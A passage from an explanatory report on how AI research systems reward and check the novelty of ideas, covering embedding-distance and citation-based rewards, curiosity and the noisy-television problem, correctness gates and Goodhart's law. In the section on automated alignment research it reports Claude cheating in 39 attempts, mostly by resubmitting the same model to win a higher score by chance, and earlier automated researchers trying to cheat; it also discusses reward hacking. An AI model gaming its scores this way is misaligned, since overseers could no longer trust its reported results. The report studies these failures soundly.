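The audit measures catch rates with the original paper always in the pool, so it tests whether a check can recognise a match, not whether it can find one among millions of papers. Of 160 disguises, CLAIMNOV caught 154 with pools of about 20 papers and 141 with pools of about 200, and most of the loss was among the heaviest disguises. In the larger pools, CoI-Agent caught 35 of the 40 heaviest disguises and CLAIMNOV caught 28. However, CoI-Agent also rejected eight of them after the original had been removed, while CLAIMNOV rejected one.

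Searching the open literature is harder still. Shahid and colleagues' full checker rejected 90% of 58 old ideas, but only 5% when it used the top ten results of keyword searches. On average, those results included only about one of the ten papers the full checker had selected. AI Scientist and CoI-Agent both rely on search queries that a language model writes, so in ordinary use they may well miss papers that the audit gave them.

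The audit also provides little evidence about what happens when a generator responds to rejections. Liu and colleagues ran a small pilot in which each check could return an idea to the generator up to three times. CLAIMNOV rejected three of 40 first attempts and CoI-Agent rejected one, too few to show whether the replacements were newer. CLAIMNOV's final verdict costs about a quarter as much as CoI-Agent's, but with pools of around 180 papers, its whole process cost nearly twice as much per idea (8.7 cents against 4.7).

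## What is rewarded in place of novelty when models are trained to propose ideas?

The novelty checks in AI research systems filter ideas without changing the model that writes them. To train a model to write newer ideas, developers need an automatic substitute for novelty to use as the reward. Recent systems have used distance from retrieved papers, predicted citations, a language model's scores for a proposal and the steps that led to it, and agreement with a published paper. Others use debates between models, or give a novelty bonus only to correct answers.

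Shahhosseini and colleagues note that training methods with an explicit novelty signal often do well in storytelling but struggle in science, where ideas must also be sound. Each system below compares several ideas written for the same prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards.

### Distance from retrieved papers

*Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (2025), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, includes an experiment in test-time reinforcement learning, which means training a model on the questions it has to answer, without reference answers. Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, wrote eight ideas for each question. An online search retrieved four related papers, and a program compared the embedding of each idea with theirs:

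average similarity = (cos₁ + cos₂ + cos₃ + cos₄) / 4

innovation score = 10 × (1 − average similarity), limited to the range 0 to 10

novelty reward = 1 if the innovation score is above 5, otherwise 0

The model also received a reward of 1 for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. An idea with similarities of 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 has an average similarity of 0.45 and a score of 5.5, so it receives the novelty reward. If each similarity were 0.1 higher, the score would be 4.5 and it would not receive the novelty reward.

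During training, the average novelty score of the model's ideas rose from 49.36 to 62.06. The researchers illustrate the change with a question about predicting RNA's three-dimensional structure. Before training, the model proposed joining two existing techniques. Afterwards, it proposed a "dual-branch transformer", a differentiable physics engine and a module for estimating uncertainty. The second answer is more specific, but all three components are of familiar kinds in machine learning, and an earlier paper may have combined them.

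Several things besides new ideas could score above 5. The cases below are inferences from the formula, not findings of the paper, and their similarity values are invented for illustration.

- An answer to a different question. A design for a bread oven might have an average similarity of 0.1 to four papers on RNA, which gives a score of 9.
- An old idea that the search misses. If none of the four papers contains the idea, a method from twenty years ago can pass as easily as a new one.
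- A copy of one of the four papers. If its similarity is 1.0 to the paper it copies and 0.3 to each of the others, the average is 0.475 and the score is 5.25. Using only the closest paper would prevent this.
- A known idea in unfamiliar words. Invented names and vocabulary from another field can lower the similarity without changing the idea.

The reward can also miss new ideas. A proposal that a drug raises blood pressure would probably have an embedding very close to those of papers reporting that the drug lowers it, and could fail for that reason. How often such errors happen depends on the embedding model, since some models give even unrelated texts a similarity above 0.5.

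Because of the threshold, an idea that scores 9 earns no more than one that scores 5.1, so training doesn't push the model ever further from the literature. But once all eight ideas pass, they earn the same reward and training can't favor one over another, even if they passed by switching to a different topic.

The researchers warn that optimising for novelty alone risks producing implausible ideas, and recommend adding rewards for rigour, feasibility, safety and cost. These rewards would probably deal with the bread oven, but they would not help much with old ideas that the search misses, because many of those are rigorous and feasible.

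### Predicted citations

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model called Scientific Judge to predict which papers researchers will cite, then used it to reward the ideas proposed by a second model, Scientific Thinker.

The Judge was trained on 720,341 pairs of papers drawn from 2.1 million preprints posted through 2024. The papers in each pair came from the same field and about the same time, but one had significantly more citations. The matching matters because older papers have had longer to collect citations, and papers in large fields have more potential readers. The Judge reads the titles, abstracts and dates, reasons about them, and picks a paper. It receives a reward of 1 for picking the one with more citations and 0 otherwise.

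The table gives accuracy before and after training for the larger of two main versions, which has about 30 billion parameters. An answer counted as correct only if the model picked the right paper in both orders, so random guessing would score about 25%.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs from the same fields and period | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Papers published in 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
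| Which ICLR submission had higher review scores | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Which paper received more online attention | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Physics papers, after training only on computer science | 64.4% | 70.9% |
| Mathematics papers, after training only on computer science | 79.9% | 83.3% |

On the first test, the trained Judge did slightly better than GPT-5.4, which scored 81.6%. Its gains held up when Tong and colleagues compared papers linked to the same researcher or on closely similar topics, so it doesn't rely only on recognising prominent groups or fashionable subjects. It improved less on fields it hadn't been trained on. Training on computer science alone raised accuracy on physics by 6.5 points, compared with 16.8 points for training on all fields. The 2025 papers had had little time to collect citations, so the test that used them mostly measures early attention.

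Scientific Thinker receives the title and abstract of a highly cited paper from 2025 and proposes a follow-up. The Judge compares every pair of ideas in a group of G, and each idea's reward is its share of wins:

reward = number of wins / (G − 1)

If there are five ideas, an idea that beats three of the other four gets a reward of 0.75. Tong and colleagues trained two sizes of Thinker on 4,000 papers, using a smaller version of the Judge to provide the rewards.

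Tong and colleagues evaluated the Thinker by having three other language models decide, by majority vote, which idea had the higher potential impact. The larger Thinker beat its own untrained version 81.5% of the time, and 83.0% of the time when the starting papers were newer than those used in training. But a Thinker trained with the *untrained* Judge as its reward model still won 73.0% and 70.5% of the time on the same two tests. Much of the improvement therefore came from optimizing for the judgments of a language model with no special training on citations. The researchers acknowledge that they relied mainly on language models for evaluation, and that nobody has tested the ideas in experiments.

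Past citations may favour familiar ideas. An idea that extends a popular method has an audience ready to cite it, but one that opens a new topic may not at first. Pairing papers from the same field reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it, because a field contains both popular topics and topics that few people work on. Tong and colleagues also note that some important papers collect few citations at first. A model that learns from early citations would undervalue such papers, including Mendel's.

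It is reasonable to suspect that the Judge marks down unfamiliar ideas, but Tong and colleagues did not test this. The Judge may instead have learned to favour moderate originality, since Uzzi and colleagues found that mostly conventional papers with a few unusual pairings are cited more.

A more basic problem is that the Judge doesn't search for earlier work. It would probably rate a reworded version of a famous paper as having great potential. Like other rankings, its comparisons produce winners even when every idea is old.

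### Rewarding the steps as well as the proposal

Another approach is to have a language model score the proposal, and perhaps also the steps that led to it. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* compares scoring the proposal alone with scoring both. Its system, AI Night-Scientist, takes up to five steps to write a research proposal. It can search for papers, simulate a debate with colleagues, challenge an assumption or write a draft. For every action except drafting, it also chooses how unconventional to be, on a five-level scale. The researchers trained it on the titles of 4,414 grants from the US National Science Foundation, mostly in computing, engineering and mathematics.

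The outcome reward is the average of three scores for the final proposal:

- Precedence: how far its ideas are from earlier work that a search retrieves.
- Feasibility: how credible and specific its plans are. The weakest plan sets the score.
- Relevance: how well it addresses the problem in the grant title.

The process reward scores each intermediate step separately on exploration, meaning whether it introduces a direction not found in the earlier steps, and on its contribution to the final proposal. The outcome and process rewards each make up half of the combined reward.

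To test the two rewards, the researchers ran 8-billion-parameter versions of the system on 491 other grant titles. They compared each proposal with a reference proposal that GPT-5.1 had reconstructed from the funded project's abstract, reported outcomes and likely publications. GPT-5.1 judged originality, and Tong and colleagues' Scientific Judge predicted citations. The last two rows measure how evenly the proposals were spread over seven categories, where 1 is perfectly even. Brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

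| Measure | Outcome reward only | Outcome and process |
|---|---|---|
| Wins on originality | 56.3% (51.6–60.9) | 61.6% (57.0–66.1) |
| Wins on predicted citations | 29.9% (25.8–34.4) | 26.2% (22.3–30.5) |
| Variety of research approaches | 0.943 (0.907–0.962) | 0.853 (0.807–0.887) |
| Variety of contribution types | 0.425 (0.412–0.435) | 0.362 (0.338–0.384) |

The researchers conclude that process rewards favour originality over breadth. The evidence for the loss of breadth is fairly good, but the gain in originality is small enough to be due to chance. The intervals also account only for the choice of test proposals, so another training run with either reward could produce different results.

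A version of the system without the creativity levels won 46.6% of originality comparisons after training on outcomes alone, but only 6.5% after training with the combined reward. The researchers infer that process rewards help only when the model can choose how unconventional each action should be. However, this version also scored 6.5% before any training, so the combined reward may have failed to train it.

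One example concerned using AI to improve recorded lectures. After training on outcomes alone, the model proposed turning each recording into a live session with an AI system that asks questions and gives hints. With the combined reward, it proposed AI presenters that deliberately make errors for students to find. The researchers considered this the most novel proposal, but it also included precise figures for improved retention that nobody could verify. A single example can't show whether the process reward caused this.

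The process reward is only indirectly connected to novelty. A well-known idea counts as exploration if the model has not already raised it in the same attempt, and a step can contribute a great deal to a proposal that isn't new. Precedence is the only part of the combined reward that compares ideas with the literature. It makes up a third of the outcome reward and a sixth of the combined reward, so high feasibility and relevance can offset low novelty.

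The absolute win rates on originality may also be too high. GPT-5.1 compared each proposal with the closest paper found by a search. The reference proposals were based partly on papers from the funded projects, so if the search could return those papers, the references would have looked unoriginal. This would have helped both versions of the system, so it shouldn't much affect the comparison between the two rewards.

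### Guessing what a published paper contributed

*GIANTS* (He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues, 2026) rewarded a model for proposing insights similar to those in real papers. For each paper, a language model extracted the main insight and identified two earlier papers whose ideas the paper combined. The model being trained saw only summaries of the two earlier papers and had to propose an insight. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the proposal's similarity to the real insight from 1 to 10, and that score was the reward.

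The training set contained 10,335 examples from language technology, all based on papers published before July 2023. The test set covered eight broad subject areas and used later papers. The trained model, GIANTS-4B, had similarity scores 35% higher than those of Gemini 3 Pro, a much larger model. Gemini 3 Pro was also the main judge, and several other judge models gave consistent results. On 60 insights, the judge's scores correlated at 0.76 with the average ratings of two doctoral students.

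GIANTS-4B seems to get closer to the real insights, but it may sometimes do so by recalling them rather than working them out, and some of the reward may have gone to that recall. The July 2023 cutoff applied only to the extra training. The underlying model, Qwen3-4B, came out in 2025, so its original training text could include many papers from both the training set and the test set.

Even without recall, using this reward to encourage novelty is paradoxical. Each target was new when it was written, but it has since been published, and the model scores highest by reproducing it. Suppose the model writes two insights from the same pair of papers. One restates the published insight and scores 9, and the other is a new idea and scores 3. Training makes the rediscovery more likely and the new idea less likely, even if the new idea is better. He-Yueya and colleagues accept that the published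 insight is "just one of many possible subsequent ideas", and they do not claim to optimise for open-ended novelty.

The best defence of such a reward is that a model can practise on past discoveries. If it learns how researchers combined papers before 2023, it could apply the same skill to two papers from last month that nobody has yet combined, and so propose something new. But the better it predicts what researchers will do next, the more likely they are to reach the same idea soon without it. Such ideas may also be close to what patent law calls obvious. The choice of targets probably pushes the model further towards them, since He-Yueya and colleagues kept only the most cited paper when several had combined the same pair.

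A little evidence suggests that training on rediscovery doesn't make a model's ideas look old. In the Night Science tests, GIANTS-4B won 35.6% of originality comparisons, against 12.2% for GPT-4.1. The comparison was not quite fair, because the researchers used the grant's abstract to choose two papers for GIANTS-4B, while GPT-4.1 worked without retrieved papers.

### Rubrics drawn from published papers

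A rubric, or list of requirements, is a looser way to use a published paper. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, had a language model read 6,872 machine-learning papers. From each one it extracted a research goal and a set of requirements for a good plan, which another model cut to ten. The model in training saw only the goal and wrote a plan. A frozen copy of the original model graded the plan, with access to the rubric and a reference solution:

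reward = (requirements satisfied / total requirements) − 1 if the plan breaks the format rules

The format rules include a limit of 750 words. A plan that satisfies seven of ten requirements earns 0.7, or −0.3 if it exceeds that limit. A requirement counts as satisfied only if the relevant part of the plan also follows seven general guidelines, such as being specific, well justified and cost-efficient.

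Twenty-five machine-learning experts compared the trained and untrained models' plans for 100 goals and preferred the trained model's 70% of the time. They found its plans sounder and more likely to produce good results, but more often considered the untrained model's plans feasible and clear. The experts rated 84% of the rubric items as at least necessary for a good plan. After about 120 training steps, the grader's scores kept rising but began to diverge from a stronger model's scores, so Goel and colleagues used the model from step 100.

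Rubrics weaken the rediscovery paradox but don't remove it. One goal is to find a way to improve the instructions that language models use to operate software tools. Half of its rubric restates the goal's requirements, such as full automation. The other half adds features the goal doesn't mention, including a trial-and-error method modelled on how people learn to use tools. These features probably come from the original paper's solution, and a plan that solved the problem differently would lose marks even if it worked.

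Neither this rubric nor the general guidelines include novelty as a criterion. Goel and colleagues deliberately leave judgments of novelty and value to the researchers who set the goals. This is sensible for a tool that helps people carry out their own ideas, but it means the 70% result is not evidence of greater novelty.

### Would a copy of an old paper earn the reward?

The last column of the table compares these rewards by what would happen if a model copied an old paper. Its entries are inferred from how each reward works, not reported in the studies.

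| Substitute for novelty | Training material | Main result | Would a copy earn a high reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from four retrieved papers | Research questions without answers | Novelty score rose from 49.36 to 62.06 | Yes, if the search misses the original and the other papers are distant enough |
| Predicted citations | 720,341 pairs for the Judge; 4,000 papers for the Thinker | Larger Thinker beat its untrained version 81.5% of the time, according to language models | Probably, if the original resembles highly cited work |
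| Scores for the proposal, with or without its steps | 4,414 grant titles | Won 56.3% of originality comparisons, or 61.6% with process rewards | Possibly, because novelty is a sixth to a third of the reward |
| Agreement with a published paper: its main insight | 10,335 pairs of earlier papers | Similarity scores 35% above Gemini 3 Pro's | Yes, if it copies the target paper |
| Agreement with a published paper: a rubric | 6,872 research goals | Experts preferred the trained model's plans in 70% of comparisons | Probably, if it copies the paper behind the rubric |

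Only the first and third rewards involve a search for earlier work, and both depend on what the search finds. The others could still help a model propose good ideas, and a developer could filter the ideas for novelty afterwards.

The studies also use one another's substitutes for novelty as evidence of quality. He-Yueya and colleagues report that a version of Scientific Judge preferred GIANTS-4B's insights to the untrained model's in 68% of comparisons. In the Night Science tests, the same kind of judge preferred GIANTS-4B's proposals to the reference proposals only 1.6% of the time, even though GPT-5.1 judged them more original in 35.6% of cases. The reference proposals were much stronger competition than the untrained model's insights, so the two citation results don't contradict each other. But the gap between 1.6% and 35.6% shows that a model can do much better on one substitute than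 on another, and neither figure measures how many of the ideas were new.

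## If results can be checked, how can novelty be rewarded among them?

A program can check little in a research proposal, but it can sometimes check more in a finished result. It can compare the answer to a maths problem with the known answer, or measure whether a change to a model improved it. A developer can then give a novelty bonus only to results that pass the check, or reward only the measured outcome and hope that this leads to new methods. Two older lines of research show why a novelty reward needs a check of this kind.

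### Novelty search

In evolutionary computation, a program makes random changes to a population of candidate solutions and keeps the ones that score best. The score usually measures progress towards a goal, and selecting for that progress can lead the search into a dead end. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) describes the standard example, a simulated robot in a maze. If the score is closeness to the exit, a robot stuck behind a wall next to the exit scores higher than one that has moved away to go round the wall, so the search discards the second robot.

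Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, ignored the goal and kept whichever robots behaved least like earlier ones. Their method, called novelty search, stores past behaviours in an archive. *Agent Spaces* (2021) gives the usual score for a new behaviour, its average distance from the k most similar behaviours in the archive:

novelty = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ) / k

In the maze, the distance between two behaviours is the distance between the robots' final positions, and k was originally 15, according to *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017). A robot therefore scores well by stopping where no other robot has stopped.

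Novelty search reached the exit after far fewer trials than a search that rewarded closeness to the exit. In a second task, it produced two-legged robots that walked significantly farther than those from a goal-based search. Lehman and Stanley argue that many different robots behave in the same way, which leaves relatively few behaviours to explore. Once the search has used up the simple ones, they say, it has to try more complex ones.

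This argument transfers poorly to research ideas. A maze has limited floor space, and the exit is part of it, so robots that spread out will eventually find it. The space of possible texts is much larger and consists mostly of nonsense. Somebody also has to decide what counts as a behaviour. In the maze, final position was a helpful choice because the goal was itself a position. Lehman and Stanley themselves say that novelty search is "not a panacea". *Adaptive Combination of a Genetic Algorithm and Novelty Search for Deep Neuroevolution* (2022) points out that even where the method works, it may come close to a good solution and then move on without improving it.

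### Curiosity and the noisy television

Curiosity rewards use surprise instead of distance. An agent in a game predicts what it will see next, and its reward is the size of its error. Familiar places become predictable and stop producing reward, so the agent explores elsewhere. The idea dates from 1991. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), agents with no other reward learned to play many Atari games and got through more than 11 levels of a Mario game.

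The weakness is that random events remain surprising. The same study put a television in a maze and let the agent change the channel at random. This drastically slowed learning, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently in long runs. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes watching the television as reward hacking because the agent earns a high reward without learning anything useful.

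Researchers have tried several remedies. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) has the agent predict only features that it can influence, so it gets no reward for failing to predict how leaves move in the wind. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) notes that this remedy fails when the agent holds the remote control, because the agent then influences the television. Another approach, also from 1991, rewards a fall in the prediction error instead of the error itself.

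*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) develops a version of that approach and tests it on a grid in which half the squares show 200 random black or white pixels on every visit. The best possible prediction is 0.5 for every pixel, which always leaves an error of √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07. An agent rewarded for error would keep getting rewards for visiting these squares, while an agent rewarded for improvement would stop getting them once it could predict no better.

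### The correctness gate

A language model rewarded for unusual answers could produce the textual equivalent of a noisy television. The correctness gate is a simple defence:

bonus = novelty score if the answer is correct, otherwise 0

Developers mostly use the gate to keep a model's correct answers varied. When every answer in a group is correct, standard training does not favour any of them over the others. Over time the model tends to settle on a few ways of solving problems, so repeated attempts are less likely to solve a hard one. A gated bonus makes training favour the less common correct answers.

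The gate also has a drawback. An original attempt that fails at the last step gets no bonus, and if every answer to a problem is wrong, the bonus has no effect. By contrast, novelty search helped in the maze because it kept robots that had not yet succeeded but had got somewhere useful.

### ExTra: distance from earlier answers

Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, compare the embedding of each correct answer with the embeddings of other answers to the same problem. These include answers from the same group and the model's six most recent correct answers. The bonus depends only on the most similar one:

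b = 1 − highest cosine similarity

total = (r − average reward) / standard deviation + γ × b

Here r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average and standard deviation are taken over the group, and γ (1 by default) sets the strength of the bonus. If all the answers in a group get the same reward, the first term is zero.

Suppose all six answers in a group are correct. Five have a highest similarity of 0.9 and one has 0.6, so their totals are 0.1 and 0.4. Training reinforces all six, but the unusual one most strongly. Hu and colleagues add the bonus after standardising the rewards because adding it earlier could shrink or distort the effect of the reward for correctness. In this example, adding it earlier would give the unusual answer 2.24 and the others −0.45, so training would discourage five correct answers. These values would be the same even if the unusual answer's similarity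 were 0.89.

ExTra uses a separate mechanism to recover some of what the gate discards when every answer to a problem is wrong. It finds the partial solution during which the model was least uncertain about its next words, and has the model continue from there in a later round.

### The frozen-reference bonus: surprise to an earlier copy

Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, use surprise instead. They first trained a model with 7 billion parameters to imitate worked solutions to logic puzzles, then kept an unchanged copy of it as a reference. During reinforcement learning, the copy calculates how improbable it finds each token of a correct answer, given the text before it:

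surprise of a token = −log(probability of the token)

s = average surprise of the 100 most surprising tokens

Answers are about 25,000 tokens long, and most of those tokens are easy to predict, so their average surprise would hardly differ between answers. The 100 most surprising tokens are more likely to include points where the reasoning took an unusual turn. Because the copy never changes, the standard of surprise doesn't shift as the model learns.

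The method then standardises the scores among the correct answers to the same puzzle, limits the results to between −2 and 2, and adds a tenth of each result to that answer's ordinary reward. Suppose four correct answers score 2.0, 2.2, 2.4 and 3.4. Their average is 2.5 and their standard deviation is about 0.54.

| Answer | Surprise score | Standardised score | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
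| Correct | 2.0 | −0.93 | −0.093 |
| Correct | 2.2 | −0.56 | −0.056 |
| Correct | 2.4 | −0.19 | −0.019 |
| Correct | 3.4 | 1.67 | +0.167 |
| Wrong | any | none | 0 |

The least surprising correct answers lose a little reward but still earn much more than a wrong answer. A wrong answer gets no bonus, however original, though it may earn partial credit for the parts of the puzzle it got right. Standardising also hides how large the differences are. Scores of 2.00, 2.02, 2.04 and 2.14 would produce the same changes in reward.

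### Do the bonuses help?

Both groups tested their models on maths problems. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in one attempt and the percentage solved at least once in several attempts.

| Model and test | Training | One attempt | Several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, average of six tests | Standard | 47.1 | 66.4 (of 16) |
| | With ExTra's bonus alone | 51.1 | 70.6 |
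| | With both parts of ExTra | 52.0 | 73.2 |
| OLMo3-7B, OlymMATH-Hard | Standard | 2.8 | 29.0 (of 32) |
| | With the frozen-reference bonus | 3.2 | 36.0 |

ExTra's gains were smaller on a second model, at 1.0 point for one attempt and 2.6 points for 16. When Hu and colleagues raised the bonus's strength, γ, from 1 to 5, the results fell to 41.6% and 60.9%, below standard training, so even a gated bonus can outweigh the reward for being right if it is too strong. Comparing embeddings also worked better than counting unusual sequences of four words, which suggests that variety of content is more useful than variety of wording.

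The frozen-reference result is interesting because the reinforcement learning used only puzzles, while the test was mathematics. Standard training had made the model much less likely to propose a tentative idea or abandon a failed one. With the bonus, it backtracked as often as it had before training and recovered about 60% of its earlier rate of proposing ideas. The effect on puzzle accuracy was mixed. On one kind of puzzle, accuracy was 46.0% with the bonus and 79.5% with standard training, while on another it was 66.7% with the bonus and 53.5% with standard training.

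However, the seven-point gain in mathematics could easily be due to chance. Of the test's 100 problems, both models solved 20, the model trained with the bonus solved 16 that the other missed, and the other solved nine that the first missed. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur more than one time in five. The 36% also comes from the point in training when the model's maths results were best. On two easier tests, the models differed by only one or two points, and each led on one.

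Both gates check only the final answer, not the reasoning. The formulas imply that a model could earn a bonus by adding irrelevant text to a correct solution. A long digression would make the solution less similar to earlier ones, and 100 random words among 25,000 tokens could raise its surprise score. The noisy-television problem could therefore recur even in answers that pass the check.

### New compared with what?

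ExTra compares an answer with the model's recent answers, and the frozen-reference bonus compares it with what an earlier version of the model would probably have written. Neither compares it with the literature, so in Boden's terms they reward something like psychological creativity. They could give a large bonus to a textbook proof that the model seldom writes, and almost none to a proof that is new to mathematicians but resembles the model's last attempt.

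Both methods are meant to improve reasoning on problems that people have already solved, so this is not a flaw in either. A developer who wants new results could still use the gate to restrict the bonus to correct answers, but would have to get the novelty score from a search of earlier work, and such searches have all the weaknesses of the novelty checks described earlier.

### Rewarding only a measured outcome

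The alternative is to leave novelty out of the score. If known methods fall short of a goal, a system that gets closer to it may have found something new. The largest recent test of this approach, from Anthropic's fellowship programme, is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), in which Claude Opus 4.8 searched for ways to train bad behaviour out of small open models. The score guided Claude's search but was not used to train Claude.

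They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour: sycophancy, compliance with jailbreaks (disguised harmful requests), obedience to instructions hidden in data, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and hiding uncertainty. For each, five copies of Claude worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read a survey of the literature, proposed a training method, trained the target model for about half an hour and received a score. The copies could read and build on one another's results.

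The score combined three to five public benchmarks. For each benchmark, a separate program calculated how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the method had closed:

gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

Raising a benchmark score from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to 1.0. The overall score was the geometric mean of the fractions closed on each benchmark, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. Methods that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions did not count.

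The best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap. The top method for each behaviour also improved on the original model on a benchmark Claude had never seen. The researchers then tested one leading method for each behaviour on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in conversations another Claude model had designed to provoke the behaviour. These methods helped on the larger models and in almost all the conversation tests.

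Using several benchmarks seems to have been essential. When the researchers scored Claude on a single benchmark for hidden instructions, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but 2.0% on one related benchmark and −11.9% on another. Some hidden tests were easier than others because they used a different part of a benchmark that Claude was already optimising. The check for damage was also lenient. It rejected none of the ten winning methods, although all of them lowered instruction-following scores, five by 9.5 to 12 points.

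A monitor found cheating in 39 of the August study's 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, Claude resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a winning method. Automated researchers had also tried to cheat in an April 2026 study of weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one.

### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, each with at least a year's experience in AI safety and a paper on one of the ten behaviours. The ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours, and the researchers had up to eight hours for each. Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

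The comparison favoured Claude. The human researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while Claude could try a method, read its score and improve it. Claude's figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually partly due to luck. One of the seven behaviours had only one human idea. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the check for damage and scored above zero, so Claude did not have to do much to win there.

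Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison either. It shows that an automated search with feedback can beat a few untested suggestions, but gives little evidence of how Claude would compare with researchers who had the same 48 hours of experiments. In a fairer test, Chen and colleagues gave Claude a human idea as a starting point in 30 runs and let it choose its own direction in 30 others. The two sets of runs performed about equally well.

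### Were the winning methods new?

The researchers used three Claude models with web search to assess novelty. The models rated each idea twice, from 1 to 100, for dissimilarity from earlier work and for surprise, meaning how unlikely a researcher would be to think of it. The averages below cover the seven behaviours that had human ideas.

| Ideas | Number | Dissimilarity | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
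| Human researchers' | 30 | 45 | 42 |
| Claude's typical | 30 | 37 | 33 |
| Claude's winning | 7 | 42 | 36 |

On the judges' scale, a surprise score from 21 to 40 means an obvious combination of standard techniques. A dissimilarity score from 41 to 60 means an idea is recognisably related to existing methods but has a substantial component or combination that no single earlier method contains. The winning methods therefore look like modest variations on known work. They look somewhat less original than the human ideas, though seven methods are too few to be sure. The ratings also have the usual weaknesses of LLM judges.

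In the runs on sycophancy, 98% of Claude's methods followed an approach published in 2023. In those on power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, a standard technique that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. For deception, the best human idea and Claude's winning method were both based on training the model to give the same honest answer with or without pressure. Rewarding outcomes produced useful but not very new methods here, as one would expect when adapting known methods is enough to raise the score.

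Chen and colleagues also tried a novelty requirement on two of the behaviours, sycophancy and power seeking. Claude could test a method only if a judge rated its surprise above 60, but it could resubmit as often as it liked. Chen and colleagues report that the winning method's surprise score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. Much of that rise was built in because Claude could not test lower-rated ideas, so the effect on performance is more informative. The share of the gap closed rose from 23% to 34% for sycophancy and stayed at 41% for power seeking.

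The conversation tests gave the opposite pattern. The more novel method did much better on power seeking, but on sycophancy it did worse than the ordinary winner and only slightly better than no training. With one run for each behaviour, it is hard to say whether the requirement helped, but the runs did show that Claude could find competitive methods outside its usual choices.

### Which fields have such checks?

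Checkable results are most plentiful in fields where a computer can test them quickly. Programmers can test and time code, machine-learning researchers can measure a model's error, and mathematicians can write proofs that a computer checks. Laboratory scientists can often measure outcomes too, but an experiment may take weeks and cost far more than half an hour of computing on one processor. Finding out whether a drug helps patients can take years.

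Other questions have no agreed measurement. A program can't score whether a historian's interpretation is right or whether a research question is worth asking. Even within AI safety, the ten behaviours were unusual in having public benchmarks. Chen and colleagues contrast them with supervising AI systems on tasks that people can't judge well and with getting a model to reveal what it knows. They note that flawed human judgment on these two problems could let an automated researcher's mistakes pass unnoticed.

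Benchmarks are also missing for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen yet, or that seemed too minor to measure in weaker models. Some failures may appear only after an AI system has worked on a task for days. Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on these failures, because an automated researcher cannot try hundreds of ideas when each test takes several days.

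## What goes wrong when a substitute for novelty is optimised?

The harder a developer selects or trains on a proxy for novelty, the more the proxy's errors matter. In three experiments from 2026, models submitted blank templates instead of ideas, raised a test score in ways nobody had foreseen, and settled on two simple changes to a program.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about British monetary policy, that a statistical pattern is likely to break down when policymakers try to use it to control the economy. This became known as Goodhart's law, which is usually put more simply: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. The examples about novelty below are this report's own.

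- Regressional: the proxy equals the goal plus some error, so selecting high scores also selects large errors. The idea with the highest novelty score is usually less novel than its score suggests.
- Extremal: the proxy follows the goal over the usual range but not beyond it. Among ordinary proposals, those farthest from published papers may well be the newest, but the farthest texts of all are gibberish.
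- Causal: the proxy and the goal tend to occur together, but raising the proxy directly does not raise the goal. New methods often need new names, but inventing a name does not create a method.
- Adversarial: somebody with different aims exploits the proxy. The standard example is a story, perhaps a legend, that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.

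*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a causal example from language models. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, an automatic scorer may learn to give longer answers higher scores. Selecting answers by those scores then produces longer answers that are no better. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because training strengthens whatever behaviour earned the reward.

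### Choosing the best of 100 ideas

Regressional error alone can waste most of the apparent gain from a novelty score. Suppose a developer generates 100 ideas and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose also that scores and true novelty both follow normal distributions, with a correlation of 0.3 between them. The highest of 100 scores will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the expected true novelty of that idea is the score multiplied by the correlation:

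expected true novelty = 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75 standard deviations above average

The top-scoring idea of 100 is, on average, only about as novel as one that just makes the top quarter, and it has roughly a one in five chance of being less novel than the average idea. The score is still worth using, since picking at random would give no gain. Generating more ideas helps, but slowly. With 10,000 ideas, the top score would be about 3.9 standard deviations above average, and the expected true novelty about 1.2.

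A correlation of 0.3 may be too optimistic. Liu and Zhai compared eight systems' scores with reviewers' scores, and seven of the systems had correlations of 0.18 or less, which would give a gain of at most 0.45. RAG-Novelty's correlation of 0.69 would give a gain of about 1.7, but only if reviewers' scores matched true novelty exactly.

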